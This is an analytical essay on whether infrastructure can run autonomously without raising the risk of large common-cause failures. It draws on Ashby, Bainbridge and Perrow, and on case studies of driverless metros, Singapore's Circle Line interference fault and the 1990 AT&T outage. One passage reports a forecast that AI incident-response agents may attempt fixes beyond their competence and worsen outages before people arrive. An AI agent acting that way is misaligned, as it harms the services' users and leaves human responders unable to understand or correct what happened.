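# Can large-scale infrastructure be made autonomous without raising the risk of massive software failures?

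## The argument that autonomous infrastructure needs human-like planning

Infrastructure means the large shared systems that a society depends on, such as electricity, water, transport, telecommunications and cloud computing (data centres that rent out the computing power much other software runs on). Automatic equipment already does most of the minute-to-minute work in these systems. For example, relays cut off faulty power lines, signals keep trains apart, and routers send traffic around broken cables. People design, maintain and monitor the equipment, and step in when it reaches a state that nobody planned for.

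Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs and recovers without human decisions or labour. A water company could let software make every decision about its pumps and still need a person to replace a valve. Plenty of equipment also runs untouched for months but then needs an engineer to get it working again. People disagree about whether software could take over repairs as well without raising the risk of massive failures. One argument is that software could take over repairs only by planning and improvising much as engineers do, and that software with those abilities could fail on a scale that individual engineers cannot.

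### Degrees of autonomy

In supervised automation, software acts while people in a control room watch it and can take over at any moment. With remote help, nobody watches a given site or vehicle continuously, and the software calls a distant person when it cannot proceed. Operation with no people has neither a remote helper nor a repair crew. "Operator" means any person or program that watches a system and acts to keep it working.

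Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, assign numbers to a similar range. They score a system from 0 to 1 on who decides (0 if a human decides, 0.5 if a human approves, 1 if the system decides), on how hard it is for people to override it, and on how slowly anyone detects a failure. The overall level of automation is the highest of the three scores. A system might therefore score 0.9 even if a person carefully approves every action, because its failures stay hidden for hours. The scale measures control over decisions but not human labour, which is a real gap for infrastructure because a power station that needs a human electrician every week could still score 1.

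### The steps of the argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Infrastructure sooner or later meets a situation outside its operating envelope, the range of conditions its designers planned for.
2. Recovery from such a situation takes planning and improvisation, because no stored procedure fits it.
3. People supply those abilities today, so a system without people needs software that supplies them.
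4. Software of that kind is complex and hard to predict, and it brings new ways of failing.
5. Many sites will run copies of the same software, so one flaw can strike all of them at once.

If all five steps hold, full autonomy may replace frequent small failures with rare enormous ones. Engineers call the mechanism in the fifth step common-cause failure, in which many parts fail together because they share a flaw, an input or a supplier. The third step also comes up in a separate debate about whether AI systems could ever keep themselves running without humans.

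No single author appears to have published the whole argument. Its premises come from a cyberneticist, a psychologist, a sociologist and a writer on software reliability, Hochstein, who comes closest to making the full argument. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) responds to a proposal by Boris Tane, who founded a company on the idea that AI agents should be the first to respond when a software service breaks. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools and acting on real systems. Tane wants the agent to fix what it can and page a human only for new problems.

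Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but he worries that agents will try to fix an incident that is too complicated for them and make it worse. People would then arrive late and have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents had done, possibly while the agents were still working. This is a forecast, and Hochstein cites no outage that went this way. He supports it with aircraft accidents in which automation surprised the crew and recent security incidents that AI agents caused at OpenAI and Hugging Face. His post covers the first four steps fairly well but leaves out the fifth, which is the main source of the risk of a massive failure.

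### Why fixed responses run out

The first three steps rest on a theorem. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a founding text in the study of control and communication, treats regulation as a game between a disturbance and a regulator. The disturbance picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the two meet is the outcome. Suppose the regulator wants an *a*, and the table is this one:

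| Disturbance | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

The regulator can always win by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, it loses whenever row 3 comes up.

Ashby generalises from here to any table in which no column contains the same outcome twice, so that each new disturbance calls for a new reply. Let the table have *r* rows and *c* columns. A regulator that tries to hold the outcome constant must move to a fresh column at each row, because its old column cannot give the same letter again. After *c* rows it has used every column, and a second outcome has to enter. Over the whole table it therefore faces at least *r/c* different outcomes, or three if there are nine disturbances and three replies. If *V* stands for variety, the logarithm of the number of distinct possibilities, the law of requisite variety reads

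V(outcome) ≥ V(disturbance) − V(regulator).

Ashby's slogan for it was that "variety can destroy variety".

An infrastructure controller with a fixed list of responses can keep a system stable against only a limited range of problems. Designers can add responses for problems they foresee, but for the rest they need something that can devise responses on the spot, and until now they have relied on people to do this.

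The theorem supports the argument less than its users sometimes suggest. It sets a minimum number of replies but doesn't show how a regulator finds the right one. A very long lookup table and a random number generator both have high variety, but the random number generator would run a power grid badly. The theorem also can't be used to work out how many rows a real railway or power grid has, and Ashby stressed that the law owes nothing to experiment. It further requires that no outcome repeat within a column, a strong condition that Ashby went on to relax. If each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum number of distinct outcomes drops to *r/(kc)*. With 900 disturbances and *k* = 300, three replies may be enough to hold the system to a single outcome. Engineers who want autonomy without a planner therefore have good reason to try to increase *k*.

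### What automation leaves for people

Industrial plants provide evidence that people do supply the missing replies. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him. They automate what they can, which leaves him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. She cites the example of electric power networks, which were already highly automated in the 1970s but still depended on people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance and expansion.

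Handling abnormal conditions is a large part of the work left to operators. Trainers cannot simulate unknown faults, so Bainbridge concludes that they have to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, and managers expect operators to notice and fill the gaps. She finds it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. This is the second step of the argument, though Bainbridge was not arguing for autonomous software.

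The rest of her paper makes the present arrangement look much less safe than step three implies. Manual skills fade with disuse, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may set the process swinging back and forth when he takes over. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a current picture of it. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build that picture, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Manual fallback, the ability of people to run or restore a system when its automation fails, thus tends to weaken as the automation improves. Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment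 in training.

So the fair comparison for software that improvises is a person who rarely operates the controls. This is an argument against partial automation and gives some support to full automation, because a system that never hands control to a person can't fail during a handover.

Her evidence is old and comes from operators who sat in front of dials, but the problems she described persist. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to look for ironies that persisted. A more recent blog series, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies her analysis to office work in which AI agents act and a human monitors them. Her assumption about machines is out of date. In 1983 no computer could diagnose an unfamiliar fault, so that work fell to people by default. But she also expected people to stay because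 automating some tasks costs more than it is worth and because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component.

### Complexity, coupling and copies

Step four, that complicated software brings new ways of failing, draws on work that began with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on normal accident theory, classifies systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not anticipate. Its subsystems are interconnected, its controls affect one another, it has many feedback loops, and operators infer its state from indirect readings. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault in one place has an obvious effect in the next. A tightly coupled system allows no delay, no change of sequence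 and few substitutes, so a failure becomes a cascading failure, one that spreads because each breakdown overloads the next part or gives it wrong information. Perrow holds that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will eventually combine in a way that defeats every safeguard. He calls such an accident normal because it follows from the system's structure, not because it is common.

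Four failures coincided at Three Mile Island. Three of them had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. More than half the core melted. According to Perrow, the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived fresh about two hours into the accident. Both sides of the argument over human-like planning can cite this accident, because an improviser rescued the plant after trained people had spent two hours harming it.

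A planning program would push a system toward the complex end of the scale because it adds feedback loops, acts on indirect information and touches many controls at once. Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents*, the book behind the theory, that extra warnings and safeguards also add complexity and can create new categories of accident. Bainbridge had noticed a related effect in simple controllers, which compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. A more capable controller could compensate for longer and hide more of the trend from operators.

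This worry applies to some kinds of infrastructure more than others. Perrow classes power grids, dams and rail transport as tightly coupled, but he also classes dams as linear, and they mostly fail because a component gives way. He reports that ordinary component failures vastly outnumber system accidents, and he judges that Chernobyl and Bhopal resulted from large, avoidable mistakes. A software operator that prevented most avoidable mistakes but added an occasional system accident would reduce the number of accidents. A rival school, high reliability theory, stresses training, learning from experience and safety goals at every level of an organisation. Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system and found high reliability theory inadequate, but his test covers only one field, and Perrow, who reports the result, is not neutral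 between the two theories.

Software that does no planning can also fail disastrously. Omohundro (2013), in *Today's infrastructure is vulnerable*, lists disasters caused by ordinary code. One is the loss of a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, after a program that did no planning or improvising tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. Step four is best read as a claim about risk added to what ordinary software already carries.

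The fifth step, copying, happens because training a capable AI system is expensive and running another copy is cheap. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that developers can spread the cost of training over an indefinitely large number of systems. Copying therefore makes software operators uniform as well as affordable. A commentary published by Resilience contrasts this with older software, whose failures could stay local while programs controlled discrete processes. Perrow lists "common-mode connections", where one component serves several others, among the marks of a complex system. Buying from several suppliers would help to the extent that separately written programs fail independently, which researchers have tested experimentally.

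Perrow doubted that any organisation could make decisions both centrally and locally. Tight coupling calls for central decisions because only people at the top can see the whole system, while complexity calls for local ones because only people close to the equipment can make sense of odd interactions. Copies of one program, running at every site and sharing their data, might manage both, but they would also miss the same problems.

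### Ways to do without a general planner

Critics of the argument can aim at step three and deny that removing people means installing something like a person.

One way is to simplify the surroundings. Ashby contrasts a fencer, who wears no armour and must parry every thrust with a matching move, with a tortoise, whose shell makes blows and bites of all kinds mostly harmless without any thought. In his theorem, the shell raises *k*, the number of disturbances that one reply can deal with. Engineers can get the same effect by fencing off tracks, adding slack, or giving a system a safe state, a condition it can fall back to without causing harm, such as a stopped train. Perrow observes that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so. Air traffic control, for instance, became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow lanes for aircraft were practical.

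Bainbridge describes the limits of this approach. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive, but an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead. Where a failure can unfold within seconds, as in a pressurised water reactor, designers need a reliable automatic response whatever it costs. If they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Shutdown is a difficult option for electricity and water supply because losing the service is itself the harm to customers. Even when stopping is harmless, a person or a system still has to handle the recovery, such as getting a stopped train moving again.

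Remote help instead keeps the human improviser but moves her off site. It is a sensible compromise, but anyone who proposes it concedes step three, since people still handle the hard cases. The remote helper also lacks context, because someone who joins by video link in the middle of an incident knows even less about the last half hour than a bored operator in the control room. Tane would have the agent assemble the evidence before it pages anyone, which should help. But the agent must first recognise that it can't handle the problem, and Hochstein's bad incident begins when it fails to do so. A remote centre also has a limited staff. If a firm sizes the centre for calls that arrive one at a time, the staff will be overwhelmed when a shared flaw means every site needs help at once.

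Drexler, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the most ambitious reply. He proposed that general intelligence could consist of many narrow AI services, each good at a bounded task, and a mechanism that routes each task to a suitable service. No single agent would need broad goals of its own. He pictures the services as tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. When a task falls into a gap between tiles, a slower service develops a new service to handle it, backed by a still slower layer that does AI research.

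As a rebuttal to step three, this is weaker than it first looks, because Drexler counts long-term planning among the services and rejects only the need for one unified agent. Separate services do have a practical advantage. Drexler notes that a differentiated task keeps its internal structure when it is put inside a single opaque system, but nobody can see how it is organised. With separate services, people can inspect how the parts connect, which bears on the "hard to predict" part of step four. However, an unforeseen emergency is a task that no existing service covers, and a fast failure will not leave time to build a new one. Many interacting services also look much like Perrow's complex system. The fifth step still mostly holds, because a good narrow service would be reused in many kinds of larger systems, which Drexler considers a benefit.

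### Frequency, severity and a hundred sites

ITPro Today's *AI Risk*, a trade-press article, argues against handing infrastructure management entirely to AI because AI tools can be right most of the time but never reliably all of the time. People also make mistakes, so a useful comparison has to measure how often each kind of operator fails and how much damage follows.

Srivastava and Sah offer a formula for this:

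expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails, P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure causes harm given the level of automation A, and E[S | H] is the average severity of that harm. Multiplying these terms requires two assumptions, that harm comes only from failures the system carries out and that the level of automation does not change the probability of failure. The authors focus mainly on the middle term. Under some further assumptions, they show that it equals the probability that the system carries out a faulty output before anyone stops it, which engineers can influence through faster detection and better ways to override the system.

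Their main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose software lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty update. They estimate that stronger human oversight would have cut the expected loss to about $74 million and that better testing would have cut it to $45 million. These estimates deserve little weight, because Srivastava and Sah assume the probabilities behind them and infer a 98% chance of failure from a single event. The formula's treatment of severity is more useful, because the argument about infrastructure depends on severity. Srivastava and Sah treat it as independent of automation when they work out how risk changes, and they list the relation between the two among their open questions. But they add that an agent's errors may compound over many actions before anyone notices, which would raise severity as well.

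In an invented example, one hundred sites each have their own staff, and each site fails independently with a probability of 1% a year. Installing the same automation at all of them lowers that probability to 0.1%, but adds a 0.1% chance each year that a shared flaw brings down all hundred together.

| | Separate staff | Shared automation |
|---|---|---|
| Expected site failures per year | 1 | 0.2 |
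| Chance of a year with any failure | 63% | about 10% |
| Largest failure to plan for | a few sites | 100 sites |
| Expected harm, if harm is the square of the number failing | about 2 | about 10 |

The 0.2 is the sum of 0.1 from independent failures (100 × 0.001) and 0.1 from the joint failure (0.001 × 100). By that measure, automation is five times better.

Harm may grow faster than the number of failed sites, however, because a failed site can borrow crews and spare parts only from neighbours that are still working. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of sites failing together, so that ten simultaneous failures do a hundred times the damage of one. For the staffed sites, the expected square of the yearly number of failures is its variance plus the square of its mean, 0.99 + 1, or about 2. (This treats all failures in a year as simultaneous, which makes automation look slightly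 better by comparison.) With automation, independent failures contribute about 0.1 and the joint failure contributes 0.001 × 100², or 10. Automation therefore raises expected harm about fivefold, even though it makes failures five times rarer.

In Srivastava and Sah's formula, the probability of failure has dropped to a fifth and the average severity per failed site has risen from about 2 to about 50. Their analysis keeps both terms constant.

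The result depends heavily on the assumption that harm grows with the square of the number of sites failing together. If harm grew in proportion to that number, automation would do far less harm than the alternative, and the two would do equal harm if it grew with roughly the 1.5th power. With the square, automation breaks even only if the joint failure happens less than about once in 5,300 years, which no operating record could confirm. A decade's record would usually make automation look safer than it is, because in 99 decades out of 100 the joint failure never occurs and managers see only that failures have become ten times rarer.

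The size of the largest failure is easier to reduce. If the hundred sites are split into ten groups of ten, and each group runs different software with its own 0.1% yearly chance of failing as a block, expected site failures stay at 0.2, but expected harm falls from about 10 to about 1.1, below the figure for the staffed sites. This works only if the ten programs fail independently.

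## Driverless metro lines

Urban railways are the best evidence against the argument. Cities have run fully automated metros for more than 35 years, according to UITP, the international association of public transport. The software that drives these trains applies fixed rules about distance, speed and doors, without planning or improvising. So the argument's third step, that removing people requires software with their abilities, looks false for driving a train. That step is harder to dismiss for repairs, because a driverless metro still employs many people, who handle most of what the rules don't cover.

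### How trains keep apart without a driver

The rail industry sorts lines into grades of automation. In grade 1, a driver controls the train, and equipment brakes it if the driver goes too fast or passes a stop signal. In grade 2, software drives between stations while a driver in the cab watches the track and takes over if something goes wrong. Grade 3 removes the driver but keeps an attendant on board. Grade 4 is unattended operation, in which trains can run with no staff on board. Like Srivastava and Sah's automation score, the grades leave out maintenance work.

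A system called interlocking controls the points and signals and prevents a route from being set if it conflicts with another train's. Automatic train protection then gives each train a limit where its clear track ends. A computer on the train continually calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop before that limit, and brakes if the train exceeds that speed. Automatic train operation does the ordinary driving but can't override the other two systems. On many newer lines, trains and trackside computers exchange positions and limits by radio.

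The calculation is school physics. A train moving at speed *v*, with a reaction delay *t* and guaranteed braking *b*, needs a distance of

d = vt + v²/2b.

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of two seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the stopping distance is 40 + 200 = 240 metres. Real systems add margins for slopes, wet rails and errors in position. The computer responds in the same way to a broken-down train, a jammed set of points and a missing radio message, so it never has to identify why the track ahead is closed, and one response covers many of the disturbances in Ashby's table.

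Train drivers sometimes exceed the speed limit. In April 2024, a Sydney suburban train took a turnout at 101 km/h where the limit was 25 km/h. The driver had not followed the signals, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report *Train overspeed by run 805K, through BN 318 turnout, Blacktown* (2026). Continuous speed supervision is designed to brake a speeding train before it reaches such a turnout.

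### Stopping as a safe state

A train that loses contact with the trackside equipment brakes because it can no longer determine how far ahead the track is clear. Passengers are delayed, but the protection system holds the trains behind them. *Update on Signalling System Fault on the Downtown Line*, from Singapore's Land Transport Authority, describes a fault on a driverless line in which two sets of signalling equipment lost synchronisation. The system responded by restricting speed and preventing automatic movement between Promenade and Downtown stations. Engineers from the authority, the operator and the supplier, Siemens, found and fixed the fault in time for service the next morning. The software had to detect that its information was inconsistent, but it did not have to correct it.

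Driverless trains can handle many problems by stopping, but only because few things can reach the track. UITP's *Global Metro Figures* (2025) defines a metro partly by its exclusive right-of-way, a protection that driverless cars lack. Many unattended lines also have platform screen doors, which open only when a train is behind them and keep passengers from falling or climbing onto the rails.

The barriers need maintenance too. In October 2016, a platform door at Sixth Avenue station on the Downtown Line struck the side of an approaching train after a bolt had worked loose, but nobody was hurt. The operator had checked the doors in August and found nothing wrong, according to The Construction Index's *Faulty platform door prompts Singapore tube station retrofit* (2016). The barriers also don't block radio waves. *Spectrum Survey in 2.4 GHz ISM Band for a MRT Station* (2020) found one band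 in a Singapore station crowded with Wi-Fi and security-camera signals, which raised the risk of interference with radio-based train control.

A stopped train is also safe only for a while. On 14 October 2020, concurrent electrical faults cut power to parts of Singapore's North-South and East-West lines and stranded 12 trains. Batteries automatically powered emergency lighting and ventilation, which kept passengers safe. An attempt 36 minutes later to restore service by drawing power from another substation caused a second outage, which spread the disruption to the driverless Circle Line (The Straits Times, 2020).

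Fail-safe design can make a failure larger. In September 2024, a maintenance team on the Circle Line tried to repair a fault during service hours without the required clearance, and a circuit breaker cut traction power to the whole line. According to Mothership's *Circle Line disruption on Sep. 17 & 18 caused by power trip* (2024), the designers intended the breaker to shut down the entire line when safety required it. They accepted a larger interruption to reduce danger.

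All of this relies on the protection system correctly detecting where the trains are. In November 2017, a train on the East-West Line, where trains carry staff, ran into a stalled train at Joo Koon station. Almenoar and Lim (2017), in *Signal fault to blame for Joo Koon MRT collision*, reported 29 injuries and a software fault in the signalling. LTA's *Causes for Joo Koon Station, Hong Kong MTR Incidents Different* attributed the collision to the interface between the line's old and new signalling systems. The authority and the operator then separated the two systems. Stopping the first train did not protect it, because the second train did not stop in time. Designers can keep a protection system's rules simple, but they also have to get the rules right during upgrades, when two systems may have to work together.

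### How many lines, and how well they run

UITP's *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* counted more than 1,000 km of unattended metro in 42 cities in March 2018. Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030* reported a later count, by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger, of 1,686 km in 2023, or 9% of the world's metro length. By 2026, the total had passed 2,300 km, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a study by RATP Dev, which operates metros. Growth has been quick but slower than UITP projected in 2018, when it expected the total to triple by 2022 if every confirmed project stayed on schedule.

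Both organisations describe automated metros as safe, and the long record makes that believable. But UITP represents the industry, and RATP Dev bases its study on interviews and its own group's expertise. Accident rates for driverless and conventional lines of similar age would be better evidence. The comparison would also have to separate the effect of platform doors from that of removing the driver, because doors prevent falls on any line that has them.

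Delays are easier to compare, especially in Singapore, where one authority measures both kinds of line in the same way. The North-South and East-West lines have staff on their trains, and the other four lines are driverless. The main measure is the average distance trains travel between delays of more than five minutes. The distances below cover the year to October 2026 and come from The Straits Times' *MRT reliability dipped slightly in October; Circle Line had worst performance* (2026). The punctuality figures count trips that finish within two minutes of schedule. They are provisional figures for June 2026 from LTA's *Performance of Rail Service Reliability* (2026).

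| Line | Staff on trains | Train-km between delays | Delays implied | Punctuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North East | No | 4.51 million | 0 | 98.99% |
| Downtown | No | 4.18 million | 2 | 99.83% |
| East-West | Yes | 3.36 million | 3 | 99.84% |
| North-South | Yes | 2.49 million | 4 | 99.75% |
| Circle | No | 1.97 million | 4 | 98.21% |
| Thomson-East Coast | No | 0.44 million | about 9 | 99.64% |

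The published figures don't list the delays in the fourth column, but these can be inferred from changes in the figures. For example, The Straits Times' *MRT reliability hits new all-time high after previous record in August* (2026) reported that the Downtown Line's figure halved from 8.37 million to 4.19 million km in September 2026, a month with one major delay. The line had evidently gone from one delay in twelve months to two. For a line with no delays, the figure is the distance its trains ran that year.

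The two staffed lines had only about seven delays in 20 million km, and the three older driverless lines had about six in 21 million. In the year to June, the same method gives ten delays for the staffed lines and six for the driverless ones. If the Thomson-East Coast Line is included, the driverless lines do worse than the staffed ones, although LTA attributes that line's record partly to early signalling problems while construction continues. The driverless lines are also no more punctual, though LTA points out that a late train has less time to catch up on a short line such as the North East Line.

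Age and investment probably affect reliability more than whether trains have staff on board. Driverless lines are often newer than the lines people compare them with, and they have newer trains. Singapore's two staffed lines averaged only 115,000 km between delays in 2017. After new signalling and other renewals, they now average more than twenty times that, still with staff on board. LTA lists on-time rates of 99.99% for Seoul Metro and 82.9% for the New York City Subway, both of which have drivers. The cities define "on time" differently, but that can't explain the whole gap.

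Average distance between delays also leaves out their size. In the year to June 2026, the disruption that affected the most passengers was on the North East Line, the most reliable of the six. It affected more than 50,000 people on 12 August 2025, almost a tenth of the line's daily passengers. One incident isn't enough to show that more reliable lines have larger failures.

### The people who remain

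Removing drivers moves much of the human work to other staff. Controllers watch the whole line and speak to passengers by intercom. If the software can't move a train, roving staff board it and either drive it by hand or lead passengers off along the track. RATP Dev expects automation to shift jobs towards maintenance engineering, cybersecurity and supervision, while staff remain in stations to help passengers.

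Much of the work is physical. SMRT, which operates the Circle Line, says crews had three hours a night to carry out maintenance and to install and test equipment for an extension. To move a broken-down train, staff may have to couple a rescue train to it, and LTA plans to reposition levers and valves so that they can do this faster. After a signalling failure in February 2025, the operator SBS Transit restored service by replacing an electronic card. The card had shown no sign of failing in earlier maintenance checks, according to *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Chee Hong Tat to Parliamentary Questions*.

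A metro like this is highly autonomous in routine running and barely autonomous in recovery.

### The Circle Line in 2016

On 28 August 2016, trains on the Circle Line began losing contact with the signalling system and braking without apparent cause. Coconuts' *A train with faulty signalling hardware was the reason behind Circle Line's* (2016) quotes an LTA statement that this happened about 200 times in six days. SMRT suspected a recent software update and reversed it, but the braking continued. Investigators then had mobile phone signals switched off along parts of the line. According to The Straits Times' *Meet the defence engineers who cracked the mysterious Circle Line case* (2016), the trouble stopped on 2 September, before they had learned anything from this.

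The problem came back on 2 November and caused a three-hour disruption in the morning peak. This time, the phone companies shut down mobile service along the entire line, again without effect. The engineers knew that interference was making the trains brake, but they could find nothing wrong with the affected trains or the signal transmitters, according to London Reconnections' *From Rail to Road*.

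On Saturday 5 November, three data scientists from GovTech, the government's technology agency, joined the investigation. One of them, Sim, explains in *新加坡政府数据科学部门如何利用大数据协助诊断环线地铁故障*, the Chinese version of a blog post about the work, that SMRT gave them the time and place of each incident and the number and direction of the train that braked. The 259 emergency stops in the records were spread along the line, through the day and across 60 different trains, so the usual charts showed no pattern.

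The team then drew a Marey chart, which puts stations along one axis and time along the other, so a moving train appears as a sloping line. They marked the braking incidents on it, zoomed in on one morning, and saw that after one train braked, another train behind it, heading the same way, would soon brake too. The disturbance moved backwards along the line of trains, at about the speed of a train going the other way.

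They hypothesized that a "rogue train" on the opposite track was disrupting each train it passed. To test this, they wrote a program that linked two stops if the trains were heading in the same direction, the second stop was further back along the line, and the time between them was less than four minutes per station of distance, or 12 minutes for stops three stations apart. The program then joined linked pairs into larger groups. These groups contained 189 of the 259 stops (73%), and their slopes on the chart suggested that a single train had caused them.

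The suspected train did not appear in the records because its own signalling worked and it never braked. In GovTech's *The Passion of Data-driven Policy*, a colleague of the team compared the data to "the waves caused by the boat". SMRT needed more time to extract detailed train logs, so that night the team went to the depot and watched video of trains entering and leaving stations around the time of each incident. By 3 a.m. their main suspect was PV46, a train that had entered service in 2015.

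On Sunday, the authority and SMRT ran PV46 outside peak hours, and nearby trains lost contact and braked. On Monday, the team used PV46's past positions to account for more than 95% of the incidents since August. The hypothesis that led them to PV46 had been slightly wrong, since the train affected others near it in both directions.

Accounts differ on who deserves credit for finding the cause. The Straits Times gave much of it to engineers from the Defence Science and Technology Agency, who first showed that radio signals could disrupt the trains. *Mystery of Circle Line's signalling woes solved* (Tan, 2016) quotes the transport minister, who thanked both agencies. Faulty signalling hardware on PV46 had caused the disruption by sending out erroneous signals as well as correct ones.

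### Whether a built-in procedure could have found the train

With hindsight, a simple program could have identified PV46 as the cause. For every emergency stop, it would have listed the trains within radio range and counted how often each one appeared. PV46 would have topped the list after a few dozen incidents. The signalling system has to track trains to keep them apart, so the data existed in some form, although SMRT could not supply it quickly. But someone would first have had to imagine that a train with no faults of its own could stop its neighbours. Fault-finding normally starts with the equipment that failed, which in this case was the trains that had stopped rather than PV46.

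Without this insight, the operator could have used a cruder method, withdrawing half the trains, checking whether the braking continued, and repeatedly halving the group that contained the faulty train. About six rounds would isolate one train in a fleet of just over 60. But passengers would have lost half their service, and the fault was intermittent. It had disappeared by itself for two months, so a day without unexplained braking would not have ruled out the trains still running. Investigators would also have had to suspect the trains, when the software update and the phone networks looked like more likely causes.

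Better sensors could also have narrowed the search. After the first episode, the authorities planned to install spectrum analysers in the tunnels to detect interfering signals, according to Interference Technology's *Mystery Signal Disrupts Singapore Train*. A row of analysers could have shown that the source was moving at train speed, and a fixed rule could have matched its movement to the timetable.

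So a built-in procedure could have found PV46, but only if its designers had foreseen roughly this kind of fault. The case supports the second step of the argument, that recovering from unforeseen faults takes improvisation. The successful test came ten weeks after the first incident. In between, people tried wrong ideas and then used platform video for a purpose nobody had intended.

This case gives less support to the fear that software that improvises must endanger the system it repairs. The data scientists worked from records and had no control over any train, so their mistaken assumption about direction made their analysis somewhat less accurate but put no passengers at risk. An AI agent could do the same job with read-only access to the logs and propose a test for people to approve. This works because the trains stop by themselves and diagnosis can take as long as it needs. People would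 still have to run the test and replace the hardware.

The engineers' response also favours simple controllers. Khaw (2017), in *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*, listed shielding for the signalling antenna, a backup antenna and a better transmission protocol among the improvements under study. He added that newer signalling systems on other lines had enough redundancy to resist the same fault. Once people understand an unexpected fault, they can often design it out without making the next controller more intelligent, though this helps only with faults that have already happened.

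### What transfers to other infrastructure

Other infrastructure could most easily borrow the metro's division of authority, in which simple protection rules can override the software that drives the train, however complex that software becomes. Engineers could put similar limits around an AI agent that manages pumps or servers if they can specify in advance which actions are dangerous. This is easy on a metro, where nearly every danger involves open doors or a train going too far or too fast. It is much harder where an ordinary action, such as closing a valve, is only sometimes safe.

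Metros also limit the damage from flaws in shared software. Every train on a line may run the same program, so a flaw may stop them all at once, but this usually causes a large delay rather than a large accident. Differences in signalling between lines limit the damage further. The interference problem threatened the Circle and North East lines, which used older signalling, but the Downtown Line's newer system could resist it. However, as at Joo Koon, a flaw in the protection system itself can turn a delay into a collision.

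A metro's ability to stop without causing harm is the feature that transfers least well to other infrastructure. A lift, which also runs in a closed shaft, can stop and wait for a technician, and perhaps an automated warehouse can too. A water network can safely stop its pumps for as long as its tanks can supply customers. An electricity grid has much less time, because supply has to match demand from moment to moment and a hospital can't go without power for ten weeks while engineers diagnose a fault. If repairing an unfamiliar fault takes longer than a system can safely stay stopped, a fixed safety response is not enough, and someone or something has to improvise while the system is still running.

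## Two communications networks that overloaded themselves: AT&amp;T in 1990 and US air traffic control in 2026

A metro train that brakes because it has lost contact with the signalling system delays other trains but doesn't cause faults in them. Communications networks are harder to stop safely. When a machine leaves or rejoins a network, it exchanges messages with its neighbours, and those messages can spread the problem. This happened to AT&T in January 1990, when about half the calls on its long-distance network failed over nine hours. In November 2026, a flood of connection attempts disrupted the network that carries radar and radio signals for US air traffic control, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide. In both cases, ordinary equipment with no ability to plan caused the disruption by following its instructions.

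### How AT&T's switches restarted each other

AT&T routed its long-distance calls through 114 computerised switches, which used a separate signalling network to set up each call. *AT&T Crash Statement* (Kemp, 1990) reposts the company's technical report on the failure. The failure began at about 2:30 p.m. on 15 January with a minor hardware fault in a New York switch, and went on as follows.

1. The New York switch ran its normal recovery routine, which took four to six seconds. Automatic messages asked the connected switches to send it no new calls, and they marked it as out of service.
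2. When it was ready, the New York switch began sending out call attempts again. The first attempt to reach each neighbour served as the sign that New York was back, and the neighbour began updating its records.
3. A software flaw left the neighbour's signalling processor vulnerable for several seconds during the update. If two call attempts arrived within a hundredth of a second of each other, they damaged some of its data, and the processor went out of service to restart.
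4. A duplicate processor took over. A second close pair of call attempts then disabled the duplicate as well, which cut the whole switch off from the signalling network.
5. When that switch recovered, it sent call attempts to its own neighbours, and they failed in the same way.

The second step was new, according to Larry Seese, AT&T's director of technology development, whose explanation appears in *Cause of AT&T network failure* (Neumann, 1990). Under the old software, a recovering switch sent a message that it was working, and its neighbour double-checked. AT&T changed this to make the network react faster, and loaded the new code into all 114 switches in mid-December. Every switch could therefore both suffer the fault and pass it on, so the failure was common-cause as well as cascading.

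Seese also said that a switch with damaged data shut itself down to avoid spreading the problem. But the shutdown led to a restart, which produced the messages that disabled the next switch.

### The faulty instruction

*All Circuits are Busy Now*, a student paper (Burke, 1995), describes the program's logic. For each incoming call message, the program checked whether its records showed the sending switch as out of service. If they did and a certain memory buffer was empty, the program marked the switch as back in service. If the buffer was still in use, the program should have skipped the marking. The next step was to process the message and set up pointers, which record where the message's optional parts are in memory. The program should have worked on those parts only after this step.

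The programmers had used the instruction "break" to skip the marking. In C, a "break" inside an "if" clause leaves the larger block around the clause, not just the clause itself, and in this program that block also contained the processing of the message. So when a second message arrived while the buffer was still in use, the program jumped to the optional parts without setting up the pointers and overwrote data that the switch needed. If the update finished before the next message came, nothing went wrong. A software fault like this, where the result depends on which of two processes finishes first, is called a race condition.

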